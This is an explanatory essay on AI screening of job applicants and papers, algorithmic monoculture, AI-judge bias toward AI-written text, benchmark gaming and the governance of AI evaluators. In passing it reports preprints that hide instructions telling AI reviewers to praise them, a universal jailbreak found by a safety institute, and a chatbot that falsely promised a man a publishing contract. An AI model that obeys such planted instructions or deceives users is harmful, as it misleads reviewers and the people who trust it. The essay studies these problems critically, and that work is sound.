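The cut-off sets how strong the evidence for an applicant must be, and the company chooses it largely by how much time its recruiters have. The company loses little by missing a good applicant if it has 20 others. Most of the harm falls on the applicant, who has no say in the cut-off.

A recruiter picks the winner from the 20 finalists, so the company can truthfully say that a person makes every hiring decision, but nobody looks at the other 380 applications. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, also cites research showing that people who work with such software tend to rely on it too much, even when they have the formal authority to overrule it. Ji criticizes work on human oversight for concentrating on whether the recruiter judges well and neglecting whether the applicant can question the terms of the judgement.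 Advice on how to score 82 next time doesn't help the applicant question those terms either, because it takes the proxy for granted.

Ji argues more broadly that AI systems can make people feel they are choosing their future when much of the choice is already gone. The word "opting" comes from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for rare decisions that transform a life, cannot be undone and leave a person aware of what she gave up. For example, a 53-year-old might ask a chatbot which careers are realistic and then apply only for jobs in those careers. This person chooses freely at every step, but only from the list the chatbot drew up.

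Ji's opening example is more extreme. A security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry talked to a chatbot for months. It promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and told him where to meet the agent, but neither the contract nor the agent existed. The story shows how much a person can trust a machine's assessment of him. It is weaker evidence about screening, because the chatbot made false claims, while even an accurate score could discourage people from trying. It is hard to measure how often that happens.

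*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) applies its title to computer systems through which people exercise power over others by determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options are. The insurance company's software affects the applicant's interests by denying her an interview. An online form that won't accept an application without a university degree goes further and removes the option of applying. No penalty is needed, because the form makes it impossible to apply without a degree.

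Lazar measures power by how much it can do to a person, how much of her life it covers and how many people are subject to it. By these measures, one insurer that sets a cut-off has modest power, since the people it rejects can apply elsewhere, while a vendor that supplies hundreds of employers has much more.

Lazar also asks whether the software itself can hold power. If the people who designed or installed a system can effectively direct it, the power is theirs. If it follows rules it has learned, too fast and on too large a scale for them to control, the system may hold power too, and he thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT already do. The insurer can move the cut-off or switch the software off, so by Lazar's test the power in this example belongs to people. But because several parties share that power, each can easily pass on the blame. The developer can say it didn't build a hiring tool, the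 vendor that it didn't set the cut-off, and the insurer that it didn't produce the score.

People can only contest a category they know about. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, think this is the main difference between machine classification and older, bureaucratic classification. Until the 1970s, American lenders routinely judged borrowers by sex, race, marital status or neighbourhood. Anyone who looked at a map could see that banks avoided Black districts, and residents shared a grievance. After lawmakers banned such discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores, which made it harder for borrowers to act together. Some lending software now uses signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

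Gay activists could use the psychiatrists' own label to organize against it, but people whom software groups together because their phones often run low on charge don't know that they are a group. The software also learns from their behaviour and reclassifies them automatically, so they help to change the categories without knowing it. Farrell and Fourcade explain persuasively why machine categories are hard to fight, but the old categories were often hard to fight too. Lenders, for example, discriminated openly for decades before the law stopped them.

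### When every employer uses the same system

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can still be hired by another that doesn't repeat the mistake. Suppose ten employers each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If they all use one system that always gives the same answer, the chance rises to 1 in 2.

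Each employer makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, and the average qualified applicant gets five interviews. But with independent errors, about 98% of these applicants get between two and eight interviews, while with the shared system, half get ten and half get none. An auditor who checked the employers one at a time would not notice the difference. If vendors' errors are independent, adding vendors quickly reduces the share of qualified applicants shut out everywhere, to 1 in 4 with two systems and 1 in 8 with three.

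Computer scientists call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop and can lose it to a single disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can harm employers as well as applicants, even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to choose the algorithm, yet together make worse hires than if both had relied on their recruiters.

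An example using one of the ranking models they consider shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm, and both human recruiters and the algorithm make random errors when ranking them. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely for human recruiters and 0.46 times as likely for the algorithm. The best candidate therefore comes first in 57% of human rankings and 60% of the algorithm's.

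| | First firm's hire | Second firm's hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 7.14 | 5.27 | 12.41 |
| Both use the algorithm | 7.36 | 5.00 | 12.36 |

The second firm does worse with the algorithm because it has to take the next name on the list the first firm used, mistakes included. Its own recruiters would evaluate the remaining candidates independently. Even so, each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

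The loss in this example is only about half of one percent, and it would disappear if the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time. The theorem proves that a loss is possible, not that it will be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on such losses in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves open whether the same is true in other models. The stronger objection to monoculture is about the people it shuts out.

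In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring that harm by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than chance would predict. In the example of the ten employers, the result for the shared system is 512.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share some parts fail the same people. Systems trained on the same data did so reliably. Results were mixed for systems adapted from the same underlying model, and depended heavily on how developers adapted it. Two employers that buy from one vendor may therefore get different answers if the vendor customizes its product for each. The researchers report that about 700 companies, including more than 30% of the 100 largest in the United States, used the same vendor, HireVue.

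A lawsuit in California shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a shared system is responsible for repeated rejections. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers control their own hiring. An applicant who sees only the rejection emails cannot tell whether they result from one flawed system, many employers with similar requirements, or a crowded job market.

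### Do different models make different mistakes?

If different language models made unrelated errors, employers could avoid monoculture by buying from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' errors are related, using hundreds of models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

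In a set of 71 models, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Some of this agreement has benign causes. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and when the answer key is wrong, two good models will appear to make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues therefore had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and found that the models' deviations from human ratings were correlated too.

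They used those ratings to simulate employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a different model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so 20% is an upper limit on the share who were wrongly excluded.

In a second simulation, every employer had one vacancy to fill, so rejecting some people meant hiring others. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because a few applicants received many offers and could choose among them. Using the same model also helped people who could not apply widely. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely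 when they all used one model. Employers did worst with a single shared model and best when each used the latest model from a different company, though in this simulation accuracy mattered more to them than variety.

Bone and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models from ten developers, before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. They wrote 760 hiring choices across 76 occupations, each between two applicants. They changed only the name and graduation date of one applicant to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that applicant less than half the time. If the models' preferences were independent and evenly balanced, about 1% of applicants would meet that test.

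The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards. Most of the increase came from closer agreement among the models about qualifications, which is what employers want from the software. A choice between two people requires rejecting one of them, so it is not a mistake for ten models to all reject the weaker candidate.

The age gap is harder to defend. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of applicants whose graduation dates suggested they were 45 to 58, and 14.5% of applicants with the same qualifications who seemed to be 22 to 35. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants. An earlier graduation date with the same work history may look like a gap in employment, which could explain part of the difference. The models were also fairly small and were given short profiles instead of full résumés, so the percentages may not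 apply to the products employers buy. But Bone and colleagues make a good case that auditors should test several models together, because a modest bias that many models share can shut out the same people repeatedly.

### Do AI judges prefer AI-written text?

Applicants use language models to write their résumés, and employers use language models to read them. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024; journal version 2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues tested whether models favour text written by other models. For each of 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film plots, they had one description by a person and one by each of five models, all released by 2024. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders.

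The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time. People given the same choice picked GPT-4's 36% of the time. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI systems involved in economic decisions might discriminate against humans in general. The order of the texts also affected the models' choices. In some tests a model picked whichever text came first nine times in ten, and in others it picked the second almost as often, so the researchers had to show every pair in both orders.

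The results could mean that each model recognizes and favours its own writing, or that all of them like the same style. To find out, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data, comparing how often each model chose its own text with the rate expected from that text's general appeal and the model's general habits as a judge. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with an uncertainty range of −0.8 to 4.6, so the true advantage may be zero. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more. These models seem to share a taste, so an applicant would gain from using any of them, whichever one the employer uses.

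Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, ran a similar test on 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of each résumé, then judged whether their own summary or the original was stronger. The researchers defined bias as the share of times a model picked its own summary minus the share of times it picked the other. After adjusting for length, vocabulary and other signs of quality, they found a bias of 67% to 82% in the larger models. GPT-4o had the 82% bias, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time.

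Human readers also compared some of the pairs, and the models consistently chose their own versions even where the readers thought the original was better. But the results were inconsistent when models judged each other's summaries. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and none of the differences was statistically significant when human judgements of quality were the benchmark. This agrees with Żatuchin's conclusion that the preference is mostly for AI-written text in general.

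To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues asked a model to shortlist four of ten summaries. Five were written by people and five by the model, about the same five candidates. Depending on the occupation, the model's versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The model saw only summaries, though, and a full résumé would give it real qualifications to compare. Human employers reward polished writing too. In a large field experiment by Emma Wiles and colleagues, jobseekers who got help from writing software were 8% more likely to be hired.

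Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text reduced the bias from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3. Letting two much smaller models vote alongside the main judge reduced GPT-4o's bias to 30%. This second result is less impressive than it looks, because two extra judges voting at random would have halved the bias to 41% while making the panel worse at telling good summaries from bad ones. An employer should check how such a panel affects accuracy before adopting it.

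Both experiments used judges from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin's paper reanalyses old choices, and Bone and colleagues tested newer models but studied race, sex and age instead. The experiments therefore show that the preference existed and was large, but they are weak evidence about the models employers use in late 2026.

### AI in peer review

Scientists usually decide which papers to publish by asking other experts to review them. AI conferences were among the first to use AI systems in this process on a large scale, because they receive more papers than they can easily review. The AAAI conference received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to review them.

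Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built AAAI's AI reviewing system, and their paper *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes how it wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers. The system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check calculations, searched for related work and then criticized its own draft. It finished within a day and cost less than $1 a paper. The organizers labelled every AI review as such and added it to at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer.

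Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses to a survey of authors, reviewers and organizers. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors, and higher on five of the other eight measures. But they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own and focused more on minor faults. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among reviewers and organizers, 49% said the AI reviews had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 14% said the AI reviews had changed their view of the paper.

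These results show that many participants welcomed the reviews, but not that the conference accepted better papers. Answering the survey was voluntary, respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, and OpenAI donated the computing. The rules limited the system's power by not letting it reject papers. If a conference let the same system set scores, one blind spot could affect all 22,977 papers.

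Many reviewers use AI outside any official experiment. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that AI helped to write at least 15.8% of the reviews for the 2024 meeting of ICLR, another large AI conference. Borderline papers were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if one of their reviews was AI-assisted. For ICLR's 2026 meeting, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, classified about 21% of roughly 76,000 reviews as entirely AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for what they submitted. Because detection software makes errors, nobody can be sure how many reviewers broke that rule.

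ICLR also tested a more limited role for AI in 2025, when a system privately suggested improvements to reviewers' drafts. About 27% of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their reviews. *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment in AI-assisted reviewing at NeurIPS, a third large conference. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints in which authors had hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise the paper.

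### What a fair comparison requires

Human evaluators are biased and inconsistent too. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers and found that those with distinctively Black names got 2.1 percentage points fewer replies. Bommasani and colleagues cite the finding that 21% of the firms accounted for 46% of this bias. An applicant could therefore avoid much of the discrimination by applying elsewhere, which she could not do if every firm used software with the same bias.

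Peer reviewers also disagree a lot. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Repeating the process would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. An AI system that gives a paper the same verdict every time is more consistent than that, but the verdict can still be wrong.

Replacing part of a human process with AI can also help both applicants and employers. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, whom a recruitment firm randomly assigned to an interview with a person or an AI voice system. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Human recruiters made the decision in both groups, so the result is limited evidence about automated rejection.

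A fair comparison sets AI against the process it would replace. If the insurer's recruiters would have read the first 100 résumés and ignored the other 300, those 300 applicants lose nothing when software reads theirs. The comparison also needs a measure of success other than agreement with human judges, because it should count their errors too. Employers see how well their recruits perform but never learn how the people they rejected would have done. To find out, a company would have to interview a random sample of applicants from below the cut-off and hire those who did well.

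The comparison must also cover all the employers in a market. Suppose a shared system wrongly rejects only 20% of qualified applicants, while each of ten employers' recruiters independently rejects 50%. The system is better for every employer and gives the average qualified applicant eight interviews instead of five. But with the system, 20% of qualified applicants are rejected by all ten employers, compared with 0.1% with the recruiters. Real recruiters are not independent, since they may share prejudices and look for the same qualifications. To learn how much of the overlap between models is new, researchers would have to give the same applications to recruiters from different firms. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Bone and colleagues did this.

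Finally, the comparison should include how often people get mistakes corrected, and most never try. In 2023 Americans with insurance from the public marketplaces appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, according to the health research group KFF, although insurers reversed their decision in 44% of appeals. A language model can explain a refusal and draft an appeal in minutes, and an organization that can review a paper for under $1 can afford to review a rejected applicant again. If the second reader also has a 50% error rate but its mistakes are independent of the first reader's, an appeal reduces a qualified applicant's chance of rejection from 50% to 25%. Her chance stays at 50% if the appeal goes back to the model that rejected her and it gives the same answer.

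## Who decides what counts as a capable or safe AI system?

An insurer that wants to use a language model to read résumés can rarely test the available models thoroughly itself. It relies on published test scores, developers' reports on their own safety tests and sometimes outside evaluators. The people who choose the questions behind those scores, and those who decide whether the evaluators are competent, therefore act as gatekeepers for the companies whose systems judge job applicants and scientific papers.

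| Gate | Who holds it in late 2026 | Effect of passing | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Universities, non-profits and companies that write tests or run leaderboards | Customers, investors and journalists take notice | Buyers may look elsewhere, but the model can still go on sale |
| Legal definition of a high-risk or "frontier" model | Legislatures and, in the EU, the European Commission | A model below the line escapes the extra duties | The developer of a model above it must assess risks and report incidents |
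| Safety thresholds | Mostly the developer | The company releases the model | The company adds safeguards, limits access or delays |
| Evaluators | Developers' own staff, a few private groups and government institutes | A favourable report supports the release | The developer usually decides what to do about the findings |
| Those who qualify evaluators | No single body | An auditor's reports carry more weight | An auditor may lose business |

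### Benchmarks and the people who write them

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. No one forces developers to take part, but they do because buyers and investors look at the results.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains why a good benchmark becomes less useful over time. It treats a score as the model's true quality plus an error that grows as the questions get worse at telling strong models apart. A question's ability to tell them apart is modeled as φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*), where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best models, and *z* measures, from 0 to 1, how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches capability, so a question that every leading model can answer, or that none can, does little to distinguish them.

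Suppose two models take a benchmark of 100 questions and both answer the 80 easiest correctly, so their ranking depends on the other 20. Model A solves 12 of those and model B solves 8, which puts A ahead by 92 to 88. If five of the questions B missed had been in its training data, B might have scored 93 and taken the lead without being any more capable.

Esposito and Zhang expect hard test questions to become more expensive, because fewer people can write ones that the best models fail. They also expect private test-makers to invest too little, because others get much of the benefit of a good test. Both conclusions follow from the assumptions of their model. Their evidence on cost covers more than a thousand professionals and comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. It shows higher pay for work that needs judgement and is hard to reduce to rules. This suggests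 scarcity, although micro1 has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

If good benchmark questions are expensive, the companies whose models will be tested on them are likely sponsors. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and could see most of them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this when OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Epoch AI, the research group that built the set, said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch withheld some of them as a check. Publishing the questions would let outsiders find mistakes in them, but it would also let every developer train on them. Esposito and Zhang therefore distinguish publishing the questions, which damages a benchmark, from disclosing how its owners write, choose and score them, which makes it more trustworthy.

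A leaderboard's rules for taking part can also favour some companies. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

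Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, an advantage that a competitor submitting only one version doesn't get.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from the site, respectively, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run it) together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

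The site's operators replied that any developer could test privately, and that it was not unfair to the others if one company chose to submit more versions. They also disputed some of the figures. Singh and several co-authors worked for Cohere, a smaller competitor of the companies they criticized. The reply reasonably answers the charge of favouritism, but the best of 27 scores is inflated even when every developer is free to do the same. Fresh votes would gradually correct the error if the company released the version it tested. But Meta's high-ranking entry was a variant tuned for conversation, and the different version it released to the public entered the table at 32nd. The operators then changed their rules.

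### Who is able to run the tests

A developer decides who may examine a model before release, for how long and with what access. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four companies for a month in spring 2026. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round a model's safeguards) and published the result. Publishing unfavourable findings is decent evidence that an evaluator is independent. But where access is voluntary, a company that disliked a report could give the evaluator less access next time.

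Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish two kinds of control over AI testing. Design authority is control over what to test, which harms count and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that a test needs. A university team that designs its own test and runs it on free credits from the developer has design authority but only partial infrastructure authority, because the developer can withdraw the credits.

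A study of 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 distinguished between designing a test and controlling the equipment needed to run it. In some projects, Africans supplied data or labour for tests that others had designed. In others, they designed the test but relied on others' equipment. The remaining projects controlled both to some degree but lacked the resources to grow or continue. No project that controlled only the design achieved more than partial independence.

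That finding partly reflects how Adan and colleagues define independence. They call an evaluator independent only if it can run and repeat its tests and keep going over time, which is hard to do with borrowed equipment. Their study of three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes is more informative, because most of the network's ten members come from rich countries and the same division of labour appeared. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan staff created tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. The report credits them as co-authors, but no public record shows that Kenya ran a model, though the study may have missed work that wasn't made public. The available records suggest that Kenya contributed to the content of the tests but had little control over how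 they were run.

Even a well-equipped evaluator may not measure the right thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. For example, an evaluator can find that a model did not help with a dangerous task in 500 attempts, but a cleverer user might still get it to help.

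### Safety thresholds that developers write themselves

Every major developer now publishes a safety framework, which names the capabilities that would stop or delay a launch. A typical example is the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The developer usually writes the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the model has crossed it.

A company's assessment of its own model can determine who gets to use it. According to Gadinis, Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and limited it to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Everyone else had to do without it for about three months, until Anthropic widened access in July after the federal government signed off.

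A company that holds back a safe model loses sales, while most of the harm from releasing a dangerous one falls on other people. The company therefore has a reason to demand strong evidence of danger before it delays a release, although the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation gives it a reason to be cautious. Competition can also change the threshold for release. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

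Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law lets each developer decide which capabilities should stop a launch. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Where the law draws the line

A law on advanced AI must define which models it covers. Most definitions use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". California's threshold for a "frontier" model is 10²⁶, and the state reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

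A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Llama is therefore above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the European threshold. Yet its developer reported that it outperformed Llama on most of the benchmarks tested.

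Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. If a legislature used benchmark scores instead, the people who write benchmarks would have a say in which developers the law covers, and developers would have a reason to score badly.

The EU makes its threshold less crude by giving officials discretion. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of business users, and it can change the threshold itself. A developer can challenge a designation in the EU's courts,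 or ask for a reassessment after six months. A model that crosses the threshold can still be sold, but its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. The fine for a breach can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The American government may soon have its own definition. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that tells agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. If Congress or an agency later attached duties to that definition, it might bind developers, which the new name alone does not. The people who drafted it would then have influenced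 who had to comply before anyone had debated the duties.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a private body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would influence several of these gates. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. A news aggregator claimed that it launched in October, but this is unconfirmed, so the Authority is best treated as a plan.

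The idea for an AI standards body came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an American organization to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google.

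According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the Authority is meant to set guidelines for reporting incidents, define what companies' voluntary safety promises require in practice, establish qualifications for independent auditors and support outside groups that test models before release. A Chinese account of the same report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that it would set the criteria for deciding which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

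Qualifying auditors is a form of accreditation, since it attests that they are competent. Setting the criteria for evaluation amounts to classification. A body that did both would decide who needs to be evaluated and who may evaluate them, even if it never tested a model. The founders have not decided whether the body should test models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the working group think the Center lacks the resources to do enough.

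The three companies modeled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that oversees American brokers. The law requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a public body, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a court. As reported, the companies' plan copies FINRA's industry membership but not this supervision. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the new Authority's enforcement powers.

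Supporters can point out that the companies originally wanted that supervision. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea, according to 李. Officials then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry first. A private body could start work without waiting for Congress and hire from the small group of people who know how to test these systems.

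Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues for keeping the government at a distance. In his reading of Trump v. Slaughter, a Supreme Court decision of June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, so a president could use an AI regulator to reward or punish companies. He cites accounting as a better precedent. Professional accounting bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for a quarter of a century. It became independent of the industry in 2001, after the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. The example shows that an industry body can become independent of its founders, but the SEC had leverage because the accountants wanted its recognition. No government has yet offered AI companies comparable recognition that it could withhold.

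Critics worry that the leading companies would write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused them of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whom they protect. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has spoken of "moat digging", in which established companies use safety rules to keep rivals out.

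Fixed costs could make a standard favor large companies even if nobody intended it. If an approved evaluation cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of that revenue on it, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%. A rule that covers only the most capable models would spare most small companies, but it would apply to a challenger just as the challenger began to catch up. Developers of open models also could not meet a standard that required them to withdraw an unsafe model, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

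The second objection is conflict of interest. The companies that need favourable assessments would help found and fund the body that decides who may assess them. Rating agencies paid by bond issuers have some of the same weaknesses. The small pool of experts makes such conflicts harder to avoid. Possible scientific advisers reportedly included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes runs METR, an evaluator of the kind the Authority would qualify. Christiano advises the Commerce Department's centre and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

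The Authority's power largely depends on who else adopts its judgements. If its standards remain advice, Cohere can ignore them and sell its models as before. If insurers, large customers or state laws start to require an auditor whom the Authority has qualified, the Authority could become a concentrated gatekeeper without seeking power to punish. The case for the Authority is convincing on expertise and speed, but these don't give a rejected auditor or developer a way to appeal.

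### Public routes

The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Each signatory promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is not legally enforceable. The accord also doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and it leaves standards to regular meetings of the companies, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

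The promise of an outside auditor therefore commits companies to less than it seems to. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a model, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, one company could hire a demanding auditor with no ties to it, another could hire the firm that designed its controls and give it a narrow list of things to check, and both could say they had kept the promise. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the example is sound.

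California has started with the auditors, passing laws in 2026 on auditor registration and on independent verification organizations. Gadinis remarked in September that the state had registered the inspectors but that they still had no written standard to inspect against. Registration alone identifies the auditors to the public but doesn't show that they are good at the job.

Verification organizations are private bodies that a government would license to assess AI developers. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a version called "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the required outcomes and private regulators compete over how to achieve them. Competition could make assessments cheaper and better, but it could also let developers choose the most lenient assessor. The government therefore has to be able to measure the outcomes and revoke the licence of a private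 regulator that fails to achieve them. For rare catastrophes, it may have no outcomes to measure until one has happened.

Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam reports in *United States*, and this will create a steady demand for auditors. Whoever decides which auditors are acceptable will then influence whether a company can comply. In November, California's government proposed going further. Its recommendations for new legislation include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

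EU law sets the duties, but other bodies write much of the detail. The Commission has asked the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for AI, which would carry the same legal presumption as those for toys. The organizations missed their original deadline in 2025. For general-purpose models, a code of practice serves in place of the missing standards. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet their obligations.

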